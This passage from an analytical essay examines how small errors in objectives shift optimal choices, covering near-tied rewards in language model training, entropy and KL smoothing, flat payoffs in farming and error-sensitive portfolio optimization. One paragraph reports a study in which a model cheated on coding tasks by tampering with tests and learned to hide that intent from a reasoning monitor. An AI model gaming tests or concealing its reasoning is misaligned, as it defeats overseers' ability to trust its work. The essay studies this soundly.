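The ratio is less than 1 percent for an angle of 10 degrees and about 7 percent for 30 degrees. For small angles it is close to α²/4, with α in radians, so halving the angle cuts the ratio to about a quarter.

The averages are over random pairs of objectives. In one version of the theorem, the entries of w and of an error vector u are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and v = w cos α + u sin α. The angle between v and w is then close to α when there are many variables. In a second version, it is exactly α.

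The proof uses a symmetry between the two objectives: we can also write w = v cos α + z sin α, where z and −z are equally likely given v. The optimizer's choice depends only on v, so the z term adds nothing to its true value on average. If the best attainable value averages M, the true value of the choice averages M cos α, and the average loss is M(1 − cos α). By symmetry, the worst value averages −M, so the average range is 2M.

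The theorem concerns the ratio of two averages, though the average of the ratio would be more informative. Gancarova and Todd compared the two on a pair of standard test problems, using at least 10,000 random pairs of objectives for each point on their graphs, and found that the theorem was a good guide to both. A more serious limitation is that random symmetric objectives have negative weights as often as positive ones, while a planner weighing several benefits uses only positive weights. Gancarova and Todd acknowledge this and say only that the theorem gives some support to the hope that wrong weights won't do much harm.

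The loss in a particular case can also be much larger than the average. Suppose the allowed choices form a line segment, and the specified objective is level along it. Every point then scores the same, so the optimizer may pick the one that is worst by the true objective, and the loss would equal the entire range. Gancarova and Todd also prove a worst-case bound for sets that fit inside a ball of radius 1 and contain a ball of radius r around the same center. When r is 0.2 and the angle is 10 degrees, the loss can be as much as 60 percent of the range, compared with less than 1 percent on average. The set that reaches this bound has a long edge along which the specified objective is level. For small angles, the worst-case loss is proportional to the angle, while the average loss is proportional to its square.

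Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same geometry to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. In the problems they study, the total reward is a linear function of how often the program takes each action in each state. They generated random environments and pairs of reward functions, then trained on mixtures of each pair. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first as the optimization became stronger but had fallen by the end. This figure doesn't measure how far the reward fell, and some of the mixtures had little to do with the true reward. The rewards also lacked the symmetry that the average-case theorem requires. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem, but it shows that random errors can make further optimization harmful.

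The average loss over many problems can also be quadratic in the size of the error, even when no single decision changes smoothly. With a linear objective and straight-edged limits, the best choice is usually a corner, and a small error either leaves that choice unchanged or moves it to another corner. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, consider a varied stream of such problems. An error of size ε changes the decision only in problems where two corners are within about ε of being equally good. The share of such problems is proportional to ε, and so is the loss from each wrong decision, so the average loss is proportional to ε².

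In their simulations with a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, the average loss grew as ε to a power between 1.98 and 2.02. The result requires the problems to vary smoothly enough that they don't cluster where two corners are equally good. A planner who makes only one decision can't average over many problems, and if two corners are nearly equally good, a small error can move the choice to a distant corner.

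## What happens when the choice is between options that are nearly tied?

A planner can move staff between clinics in small steps, but many choices are between separate options. Suppose a language model can give either of two answers to a question, and each earns a reward of 0.80. If training adds an error of 0.01 to the second answer's reward, an optimizer gives the second answer every time, even if it always gave the first one before. The switch doesn't lower the true reward, because the answers are equally good. If the second answer's true reward were 0.795, the same error would still cause the switch, and the loss would be 0.005. The loss can't exceed 0.01, because an error of 0.01 on one answer can't cause a switch when the true rewards differ by more than that.

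This is another form of an exactly flat direction. If p is the probability of giving the second answer, the true average reward is 0.80 for every p, so any error in the second answer's favor, however small, pushes p to 1.

### From a small reward error to a jump in behavior

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyzes the same effect in programs that make many choices in sequence. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and then acting optimally.

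The argument begins with these values. Suppose an error changes each reward by at most e, and let D be the largest resulting change in any value. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action that follows. The first part changes by at most e and the second by at most γD, so

D ≤ e + γD, which gives D ≤ e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward can change a value by at most 1. This is small if each reward is between 0 and 1, because values can then be as high as 100. The own loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), by the same argument as for an objective that is nearly right everywhere.

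The set of best actions is less stable than the values. A small enough error in the values can't make a clearly worse action one of the best, but it can remove actions that were tied for best. If three actions are tied for best, the slightest increase in the value of one makes it the only best action.

Xu proves that the policy changes continuously with the reward when the best action is unique and remains so for all nearby reward functions. With a finite vocabulary, a small enough error then doesn't change the policy at all. If the best action's value exceeds the next best by Δ, it stays the best as long as every value changes by less than Δ/2. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, reward errors below 0.0005 cannot change the choice.

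To show what happens at a tie, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount ε, then works backward to a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes the raised action the only best one. A policy that always took another of the tied actions has to switch completely.

If the policy instead chose at random among m tied actions, it has to give up all but one of them. Total variation distance measures the size of this change as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The favored action goes from 1/m to 1, and each of the other m − 1 actions goes from 1/m to 0, so the distance is

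½[(1 − 1/m) + (m − 1)/m] = (m − 1)/m.

This is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. The formula doesn't contain ε, so a smaller error causes the same jump.

When two options are nearly tied, the choice jumps from one to the other once the error exceeds the gap between them. Similarly, a tiny revision of the weights can move the planner's choice from one corner to the next.

### Exact ties and near ties

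Exact ties are common when a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy that always repeats one correct response then scores as well as one that varies among all the correct responses. Infinitely many policies earn the maximum reward, so the objective is flat across them.

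*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that the rewards for competing ways of solving a problem are unlikely to be exactly equal in practice. An exact tie leaves the choice open, but even a slight difference in reward decides it completely, including when that difference is only an error. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes trained models' tendency to settle on one outcome to the objective itself, which rewards only the average return.

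### How entropy and KL penalties smooth the jump

Training can smooth the jump by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. For the two answers, the entropy is

S(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = ½. If the second answer's reward has an error of e, the specified objective is ep + τS(p), apart from a constant. The weight τ is called the temperature. The slope in p is e − τ log(p/(1 − p)), so the best policy satisfies

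log(p/(1 − p)) = e/τ.

The left side is the log-odds of the second answer. An error therefore shifts the log-odds by the error divided by the temperature. For an error of 0.01, the results are:

| Temperature | Shift in log-odds | Probability of the favored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.995% |

The earlier displacement formula gives nearly the same answer when the move is short. The bonus adds curvature of 4τ at p = ½, so at a temperature of 0.1 the displacement is 0.01/0.4, or 2.5 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.001, the formula would give an impossible 250 points, because the curvature is too low to keep p from getting close to its limit.

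A KL penalty works the same way, but pulls the policy toward a reference model instead of toward even odds. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best policy under this penalty, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/τ). An error of e in one answer's reward therefore multiplies that answer's odds against any other by exp(e/τ).

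Suppose the reference model gives one of two tied answers odds of 1 to 1,000 against the other. At a temperature of 0.1, an error of 0.01 raises these odds only to about 1.1 to 1,000. At a temperature of 0.001, the same error multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which gives the rare answer a probability of 96 percent.

For sequences of choices, Xu proves that with an entropy bonus the policy in any state moves by at most

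e/(2τ(1 − γ))

in total variation distance. The limit on the change in values is the same as before, so the temperature enters only when the values determine the policy. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) finds the same pattern in models of very large populations of interacting players.

This bound can be too loose to be useful. For a single choice, with γ = 0, an error of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, it allows a move of 0.05. That is twice the move in the table, because the bound also covers errors that raise one reward and lower the other. With γ = 0.99 it allows a move of 5, although no two policies can be more than 1 apart. So the policy is continuous in the reward at any temperature above zero, but this doesn't guarantee that a small error has a small effect.

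*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar transition when the checker makes mistakes. Let J be the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Without a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers goes to 0 or to 1, and the switch happens at J = 0. Any positive KL weight instead gives a stable mixture of correct and wrong answers, though almost all of them may still be wrong if the weight is very small.

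At J = 0, the checker's errors have removed the whole difference in specified reward between correct and wrong answers, but their intended rewards are still far apart. The jump in behavior then causes a large welfare loss. This doesn't contradict the limit on the loss, because the error isn't small.

### Where the formulas for smoothing fail

When correct answers tie exactly and the reward has no error, lowering the temperature doesn't reduce variety among them. Dymetman proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which keeps their relative odds unchanged. But if the reward has even a small error in favor of one correct answer, the odds of that answer relative to the others grow without limit as the temperature falls. The remaining variety depends on the size of the errors relative to the temperature.

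The best policy may also be one that the model can't represent. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, where each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model chooses each token based only on the one before, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last.

At a temperature of 0.2, the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The restricted reference model would have given the six other correct sequences about 49 percent. The model collapsed even though the reward had no error here, because repeating one token was the easiest way for it to be correct. At low temperatures, even a model that could represent the best policy collapsed because of the path that training took.

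### What the smoothing costs

An entropy bonus with weight τ makes the policy give some probability to worse options. With n options the entropy is at most log n, so the average reward is at most τ log n below the best. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026), which studies several agents acting together, gives a loss of the same order.

Suppose the two answers are truly worth 0.80 and 0.70. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy gives the worse answer 27 percent of the time and loses 0.027 on average. At 0.01, it almost never gives the worse answer, but the table shows that a reward error of 0.01 then moves a tied choice from 50 to 73 percent. A higher temperature weakens the effect of reward errors, but it also weakens the effect of real differences in quality.

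The cost can be much lower when bad answers score far below good ones. For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman derives the temperature at which the best policy is correct with probability μ, if the reference model is correct with probability A:

1/τ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A).

If the reference model is correct 10 percent of the time, reaching 90 percent accuracy requires a temperature of 0.23, and reaching 99.9 percent requires 0.11. At 0.11, an error of 0.01 shifts the probability of choosing one of two tied options only from 50 to 52.3 percent. Smoothing would then have almost no downside if training finds the best policy and the model can represent it.

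Experiments with language models have found larger losses in performance. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the weight of the KL penalty on tokens where the model was already fairly certain. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, were 26.6 without the penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with a weight of 0.005. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a weight of 0.04 delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy on mathematics.

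*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found less instability but worse performance at a penalty weight of 1.0. *ARMOR* (2026) also tested a weight of 1.0, and describes the effect as a uniform penalty on every change to the policy. At standard weights, the penalty still let the model abandon useful ways of reasoning. These experiments measured performance and stability during training, not the effect of a known reward error. Their weights also aren't directly comparable with the temperatures in the table, because the comparison depends on the scale of the rewards.

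Starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training can limit the loss of reward. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) studies this approach. The policy ends up closer to the one with the highest reward, but it becomes sensitive to small errors again.

A policy that hardly responds to changes in the reward can still do badly when the reward changes. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) examines the set of altered reward functions to which a policy trained with an entropy bonus is robust. For a fixed training reward, raising the temperature made this set smaller.

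### Incomplete rewards and tie-breakers

So far, tied answers have been equally good by the intended objective. Suppose instead that both answers earn 0.80 for being correct, but only the first uses the format the user asked for, which is worth another 0.30 to them. If the training reward ignores format, an error of 0.01 can switch the model to the second answer. The own loss, measured by the training reward, is zero, but the user loses 0.30 of value that the reward omits.

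Xu states a general version of this problem. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward, but in some state it reaches, one of the tied best actions would earn more of the missing reward than the policy does on average. The policy is then strictly worse than the best policy for the complete reward. This can happen without any reward error, because the policy may have settled on the wrong tied action. The result doesn't limit the size of the loss, which depends on how much the missing reward is worth.

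This explains how a model could give correct answers while ignoring instructions about length or format. It could also explain correct answers with faulty reasoning, if the reward depends only on the final answer.

A designer can use the same sensitivity deliberately. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either of two tied actions strictly better. A small bonus for the requested format could therefore switch every response to that format, and a penalty for length could select the shortest of several correct responses.

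With an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, a tie-breaker must be about 4.6 times the temperature to move a choice from a 50 percent to a 99 percent probability. At a temperature of 0.1, that is 0.46, more than half the reward for a correct answer in the example.

Xu's main example of a successful tie-breaker is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck for controlling the length of a model's reasoning. A correct answer earns 1, and the model loses 0.0003 for each token by which it misses a requested length. The model learned to follow the requested length and solved more problems than a baseline that cut its reasoning off at a hard limit. A miss of 100 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.03, but a miss of about 3,300 tokens cancels the whole reward for a correct answer, so the penalty can also change choices that were not close to tied.

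### Evidence from trained models

Most of the evidence in *The Policy Cliff* comes from other researchers' experiments, which Xu reinterprets. In one, Fu and colleagues trained several models to solve mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of its responses that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. This is what one would expect if the reward left out instruction-following, but it doesn't show a jump at a tie. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share fell only from 10.0 to 9.5 percent.

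Baker and colleagues studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. When they penalized reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model cheated less often but learned to hide its intentions when it did. Xu describes this as an abrupt move from one strategy to another, but acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, removing one dataset from the training mixture caused large changes in performance. Xu calls this suggestive rather than a strict proof, since removing a dataset may be a large change to the reward. Xu does not show in any of these cases that the old and new behavior earned nearly the same reward.

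Xu also ran a more controlled experiment, training a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and each category had its own reward model. Two training runs differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model. A third run used the first run's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

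Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-values tests that weren't part of the training. Xu charts the scores but doesn't state how much the safety reward was modified or report repeated runs. Two runs with identical rewards can also end differently, because training samples its data and responses at random. Xu acknowledges this and says the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the modified reward, or whether the model was choosing between nearly tied responses.

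All runs used a KL weight of 0.001. If the formula for log-odds applied directly, a reward error of 0.01 would decide a tied choice almost completely. But training normalized the rewards within each group of eight responses to the same prompt, which changes the effective size of an error. Training also made only one pass through the prompts, so the models may have stopped well short of the best policy the theory describes.

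## When is a large change in behavior harmless?

A large move along a flat direction does little harm if the old and new choices are close substitutes for everyone they affect, the error is small relative to the curvature, the switch itself causes little loss, and the objective measures the right things. Many cases in farm economics come close to meeting all four conditions, at least for the farmer's own profit. Researchers have argued since 1989 about how often the conditions hold in portfolio choice.

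Two choices are close substitutes for a person if swapping one for the other barely affects that person. A small own loss doesn't guarantee this, because the total can be small even when some people, such as the patients at clinic B, lose a lot. This problem doesn't arise when an investor swaps one fund for a nearly identical one, because the investor bears both the gain and the loss.

A gradient error of g causes an own loss of g²/(2k), so the loss stays below a tolerance L only if the error is smaller than √(2kL). With a tolerance of half a point, the limit is 0.1 along the split and 3.2 along the total. The condition is therefore harder to meet along a flat direction.

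The formulas leave out any loss from switching between the old choice and the new one. Suppose the planner estimates the best split from new records every year, with an independent error that has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The own loss averages 0.5 points a year. But the estimate changes each year, and following it means transferring about 8 people a year between the clinics. If retraining leads to a loss of 0.2 points per transfer, the total is 1.6 points a year, more than three times the own loss.

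Finally, the own loss doesn't include omitted values, such as the burden of patients' journeys to the clinics.

### Flat payoffs on farms

Agricultural economists have discussed flat objectives, which they call flat payoff functions, since the 1950s. Pannell (2006), in *Flat Earth Economics*, argues that even large departures from the best decision often make little difference to the payoff, and that economists give this too little attention.

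*Thinking like an economist 24*, from Pannell Discussions, gives the example of lime that farmers spread on acidic soil in Western Australia. In one situation the most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate between 1.8 and 4.3 tonnes gave a payoff within 5 percent of the maximum. The range extends 0.9 tonnes below the best rate and 1.6 tonnes above it, so no single quadratic fits both sides. A quadratic that loses 5 percent at the lower end needs about three times the curvature of one that loses 5 percent at the upper end.

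The width of the nearly flat part of a payoff curve has to be measured. *The economics of nitrogen in agriculture* (Pannell Discussions, 2018) reports that it is wide in most cases for nitrogen fertilizer. But flat ranges have limits. For lime, Pannell stresses that applying 2 to 4 tonnes is vastly better than applying none.

A flat payoff gives the farmer a margin for error, which is useful when precision costs money. It also lets the farmer consider factors outside the calculation, such as risk or the need for cash. A farmer who is short of cash could apply 1.8 tonnes of lime instead of 2.7, buying a third less and giving up about 5 percent of the payoff. Higher nitrogen rates make profits more variable, so a farmer who dislikes risk can apply less at little cost.

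Regulators can use the same leeway to reduce pollution. Pannell expects a moderate cut in nitrogen below the farmer's preferred rate to cost the farmer little, but warns that ambitious pollution targets can be extremely costly. This fits the quadratic formula, in which a cut twice as deep costs four times as much.

A flat objective leaves room for bad changes as well as good ones, so the room helps only if someone uses it deliberately. A faulty soil test that leads the farmer who is short of cash to apply 4.3 tonnes also lowers the payoff by about 5 percent, but it uses up cash that the farmer needed for something else.

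Flatness also lowers the value of information. Pannell Discussions' *New knowledge or new technology* considers research that corrects a farmer's belief about the best rate. The benefit is the difference between the payoffs at the new and old rates, both measured on the true payoff curve. Near a flat peak, those payoffs are almost equal, so the benefit is small. A better crop variety, by contrast, raises the curve, and the farmer gains the full increase.

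Precision farming, which varies the fertilizer rate within a field, depends on information of the first kind. In *An Expected Value of Sample Information (EVSI) Approach for Estimating the Payoff*, Queiroz, Perrin and colleagues used data from ten field experiments on corn to estimate the gain from adjusting nitrogen to the soil's electrical conductivity. They found an expected gain of about $1.81 an acre over a uniform rate.

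### When a flat average hides steep parts

Rogers, Ancev and Whelan (2015), in *Flat earth economics and site-specific crop management*, object that Pannell's examples treat a whole field as uniform and leave out environmental damage. They define "relative curvature" as the area between the payoff curve and a horizontal line through its peak, divided by the whole area under that line. A perfectly level curve would score zero. In their study, the fertilizer rate runs from 0 to 100 kilograms per hectare.

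The profit curve for a whole field can be flatter than the curves for its parts, because slopes in opposite directions cancel. If profit rises with more fertilizer on one half of a field and falls equally fast on the other, the average is level, but a farmer who can treat the halves separately has a lot to gain. For one barley field in South Australia, the relative curvature was 0.31 for the whole field but 0.13, 0.42 and 0.43 for its three zones. For a second field, it was only 0.08 overall but 0.32 for a zone covering about three quarters of the field.

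Rogers and his coauthors then added a cost for surplus nitrogen that might escape into the environment. In the barley field, relative curvature rose from 0.31 to 0.41 at a cost of 1 Australian dollar per kilogram, and to 0.49 at 3 dollars. They chose these prices arbitrarily and acknowledge that they may overstate the effect by assuming all the surplus could escape.

Relative curvature can also rise when the second derivative stays the same. A fixed charge on every kilogram of fertilizer changes the slope equally at all rates, so it lowers the best rate without making the peak sharper. Relative curvature can still rise because the peak moves toward one end of the range and the profit there is lower. Some of the increase in the barley field may therefore reflect a different best rate instead of a steeper objective. In that case, a farmer who ignores pollution gets the slope wrong, and because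 the profit curve is flat, that error can move the farmer's choice a long way.

### Do portfolio optimizers maximize errors?

The lime and nitrogen examples mostly concern a farmer who aims at the wrong rate, and a flatter curve makes the loss from that error smaller. Investors more often misjudge the returns on their assets, which changes the slope of the objective.

Mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, divides an investor's wealth among assets by maximizing

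U = μᵀw − λwᵀΣw.

The vector w lists the share of wealth in each asset, μ lists the expected returns, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the returns vary and how closely they move together. The risk aversion λ sets the penalty for variance. H is 2λΣ, and an error in μ causes the same gradient error at every w. If two assets are nearly identical, moving wealth from one to the other hardly changes the variance, so such a move is along a flat direction.

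Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the major problem with Markowitz optimization is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. It puts too much money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated. He warned that without constraints it can do worse than giving every asset an equal share. He still thought the method was useful in practice if investors adjusted the inputs and added sensible constraints.

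Statman and Clark (2013) quote his description of optimizers as "estimation-error maximizers". They recommend replacing the usual line of best portfolios with a range, to allow for imprecise estimates and for preferences beyond return and risk. Like Pannell, they treat a set of nearly equal options as room to pursue other aims.

In an example from *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a small estimation error leads to a large change in a portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 percent and a volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 20 percent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half of the investor's wealth in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return as 9 percent, the computed optimum puts 635 percent of wealth in the first asset and −535 percent in the second. A negative share means short selling, or selling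 borrowed assets.

The true expected return of this portfolio is still 8 percent, but its volatility is about 26 percent instead of 20. At λ = 1, the extra variance is as bad as losing 2.7 percentage points of return a year. Moving to this portfolio from equal shares requires trades worth 11.7 times the investor's wealth, which would cost another 1.2 percent of wealth if trading costs are 0.1 percent.

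Mark Kritzman replied to Michaud in a 2006 article, *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?*, that critics were exaggerating the problem. When assets have similar expected returns and risk, small errors can lead to an allocation far from the best one, but the two portfolios then have similar distributions of returns, so the mistake does the investor little harm. Kritzman later restated the argument in *Error Maximization*, a chapter of a 2017 book with William Kinlaw and David Turkington.

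The two-asset example supports Kritzman if the investor can't sell short. The same error then moves all the money into the first asset, but volatility rises only from 19.95 to 20 percent. With short selling, the investor takes such large positions that the small difference between the assets matters. So in this example, the assets' similarity makes the error harmless only because the ban on short selling limits the investor's positions.

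### Michaud's test of the eight-country case

Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's article, used simulation to test Kritzman's two examples. One allocated money among eight countries' stock indices with nearly identical expected returns, and the other used four indices with very different estimates. Michaud treated Kritzman's inputs as the truth, generated 60 months of returns from them, estimated new inputs from those returns and optimized a portfolio. He then scored the portfolio with the true inputs and averaged the scores over many simulations.

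The table gives the results for the eight countries. Utility, in percent a year, is roughly the certain return the investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

| Risk aversion λ | Best portfolio with true inputs | Equal shares | Average with estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

At λ = 1, choosing with perfect knowledge did only 0.3 points better than equal shares, while optimizing on five years of data did 1.7 points worse. The Sharpe ratio, which is expected return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, was 37 percent for the best portfolio, 35 percent for equal shares and 30 percent on average for the optimized portfolios. In the four-index case, optimizing did about as well as equal shares.

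Michaud is chief executive of New Frontier Advisors, which sells a rival method. In *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, Michaud and Michaud (2007) present this method, which uses resampling, as a solution to estimation error. Kritzman also has a professional stake, as a founding partner of State Street Associates, the research arm of a large financial firm. These interests don't invalidate the calculations, but each side chose the test conditions it considered realistic.

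Those conditions differ mainly in the size of the errors. In *Asset Allocation*, Kinlaw, Kritzman and Turkington (2017) test an optimizer by raising two expected returns by 1 percentage point and lowering a third by 1 point. But for an index with 17 percent volatility, the average return has a standard error of 7.6 points over five years and 2.7 points even over 40 years. Advisor.ca, a Canadian site for financial advisers, uses data from 1927 to 2010 to give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 12.1 percent for the return on US stocks above the risk-free rate.

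### Why close substitutes don't always help

Sampling error has another property that weakens Kritzman's argument. Take a direction along which returns have variance v. The curvature is 2λv, and an average over T years of data has an error with variance v/T. Putting these into the formula for the own loss gives

average loss = (v/T)/(4λv) = 1/(4λT).

The objective has less curvature when two assets are close substitutes, but the difference between their returns is also easier to estimate. These two effects exactly offset each other, so the variance v cancels. Without limits on the portfolio, the average loss is the same whether or not the assets are similar. Maximum likelihood follows the same pattern.

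With eight countries, the shares can vary in seven independent directions, because they must add up to one. At λ = 1 and with five years of data, the formula gives an average loss of 35 percentage points a year, even if the investor knows the covariance matrix exactly. Michaud's simulated loss was only 2 points, which suggests that limits on the shares, probably a ban on short selling, prevented most of the changes. The losses in his table also grow with λ, from 1.2 to 2.9 points, while under the formula without limits they should shrink. We would expect losses to grow if the limits fix how far the shares move, because a higher λ raises the curvature of the objective.

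So similarity protects an investor who can't sell short, as Kritzman argued, but in the eight-country case the protection was too small to make using five years of data better than using none.

### The evidence on equal shares

Michaud's simulations cover two stylized examples. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) made a broader comparison using historical returns. They tested 14 optimizing models, many designed to reduce estimation error, on seven datasets. None was consistently better than equal shares, which they call the 1/N rule.

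In the main test in their 2006 draft, they estimated the inputs each month from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the next month. For a set of US stock sectors, basic mean-variance optimization had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. Fitting the portfolio to the whole history and testing it on that same history gave 0.38. This last figure overstates what optimization could achieve, because the fit includes noise, but it suggests that equal shares were not close to the best portfolio. There was room to improve on equal shares, but optimization did worse because its errors were large.

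DeMiguel and his coauthors also estimated that, with inputs typical of the US stock market, the basic method needs around 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares for 25 assets and around 6,000 months for 50.

A simplified calculation explains why the requirement is so high. Suppose only the expected returns are unknown, and the investor can also hold cash. With N assets, the average loss from T months of data is N/(4λT). Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and R that of equal shares. If the investor combines each with cash in the best proportion, their utilities are S²/(4λ) and R²/(4λ). Optimizing is better on average only if

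T > N/(S² − R²).

For example, if S is 0.15, R is 0.12 and there are 25 assets, T must exceed about 3,100 months, or more than 250 years. Doubling the number of assets doubles the required T. Optimizing is more likely to succeed with few assets, a long history and a large gap between the two Sharpe ratios, as DeMiguel and his coauthors note.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) responds that the forecasts were at fault. Estimating returns from a short recent period can produce implausible expectations, such as that cash will outperform stocks because it did over the last five years. Kritzman, Page and Turkington built more than 50,000 optimized portfolios from 13 datasets, using three simple alternatives to such estimates. One ignored expected returns and minimized variance, another used a constant estimate from a long period before the test began, and the third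 used all the data available at each date. The optimized portfolios significantly outperformed equal shares.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) again blames forecasts that extrapolate five years of returns. That doesn't fully answer DeMiguel and his coauthors, whose main results used ten years. Their draft also reports similar results when the period grows to include all past data, which resembles the third of Kritzman's alternatives. The two groups' results may differ because stocks and bonds differ more from each other than industries do, which leaves more to gain from optimizing.

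Both sides agree that estimates of expected returns are the largest source of error. In the tests by DeMiguel and his coauthors, the model with the best Sharpe ratios didn't use these estimates. It minimized variance with short selling banned, though it did not reliably beat equal shares.

### Which disagreements concern curvature?

Kritzman's original claim, which is about curvature, is that portfolios with very different holdings can have nearly the same return and risk. Michaud's results don't contradict this. In his table, a portfolio with equal shares, which uses no estimates, comes within 0.3 points of the best utility at λ = 1. He objects that realistic errors lead the optimizer to choose portfolios outside this near-optimal set.

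The exchange over the 1/N rule is mostly about the size of the errors, as is a later one about forecasting skill. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, argue that investors with modest skill can benefit from optimizing. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Comment*, reply that this argument underestimates the errors. In their simulations, equal shares still did better when forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 with outcomes, and optimizing with short selling allowed began to do better at about 0.3. Better data could settle this kind of dispute without any change in the objective.

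Kritzman and Michaud also use different benchmarks. Kritzman compares the mistaken portfolio with the correct one, while Michaud compares it with equal shares. When assets are close substitutes, a portfolio with equal shares is already close to optimal, so optimizing can improve it only slightly. Pannell's point about the low value of information therefore applies to investors as well.

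## What happens to values the objective leaves out?

Because the planner's objective leaves out patients' journeys, these journeys can become much longer with only a small loss on that objective. The harm to patients depends on how steeply this omitted value changes in the direction the choice moves.

### Adding patients' journeys

Let m be the number of steps moved along the split, with A growing as B shrinks. Starting from the planner's best plan, suppose that journeys change patients' welfare by

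V = wm − ½cm²,

where w is the slope of the omitted value at that plan and c is its curvature. A gradient error of g moves the choice by g/k, where k is the curvature of the intended objective. The omitted value therefore changes by

wg/k − ½cg²/k².

Suppose first that w is zero, perhaps because patients have arranged their lives around the clinics as they are, so a shift in either direction lengthens their journeys. The omitted loss is then c/k times the own loss. If c is 1, an error of 0.1 along the split still moves the choice 10 steps and causes an own loss of 0.5 points, but patients lose 50 points through longer journeys.

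The objective's own loss is proportional to 1/k, where k is the curvature along the split, while the loss in the omitted value is proportional to 1/k². Making the objective ten times flatter therefore multiplies the first loss by ten and the second by a hundred. If the curvature were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same error would cause an own loss of 0.05 points and an omitted loss of 0.5. Kallus's formula for a rule trained on one population and used in another has the same form, because there too one curvature determines the move and a different one determines the loss.

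### When the move helps

The slope w is zero only if the planner's best plan is also best for journeys. Suppose instead that the curvature is still 1 but more patients live near A, so each step toward A at first adds 2 points by shortening journeys.

| Gradient error | Move | Own loss | Effect of slope | Effect of curvature | Net change in omitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | +20 | −50 | −30 |
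| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | +0.2 | −0.005 | +0.195 |

The two smaller errors make patients better off overall. An error in the other direction would reverse the sign of the slope's effect but not the curvature's, so patients would lose 70 points instead of 30 from the largest error.

A small move away from the planner's best plan barely changes the intended objective, which is flat there, but it changes the omitted value in proportion to the size of the move. With the smallest error, the omitted value changes by 3,900 times the own loss. We therefore can't tell from a tiny own loss how large the effect on patients is, or whether it is good or bad.

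If errors toward A and toward B are equally likely and equally large, the effects of the slope cancel on average, but the effects of the curvature remain because they depend on the square of the error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, patients lose an average of 50 points from the curvature.

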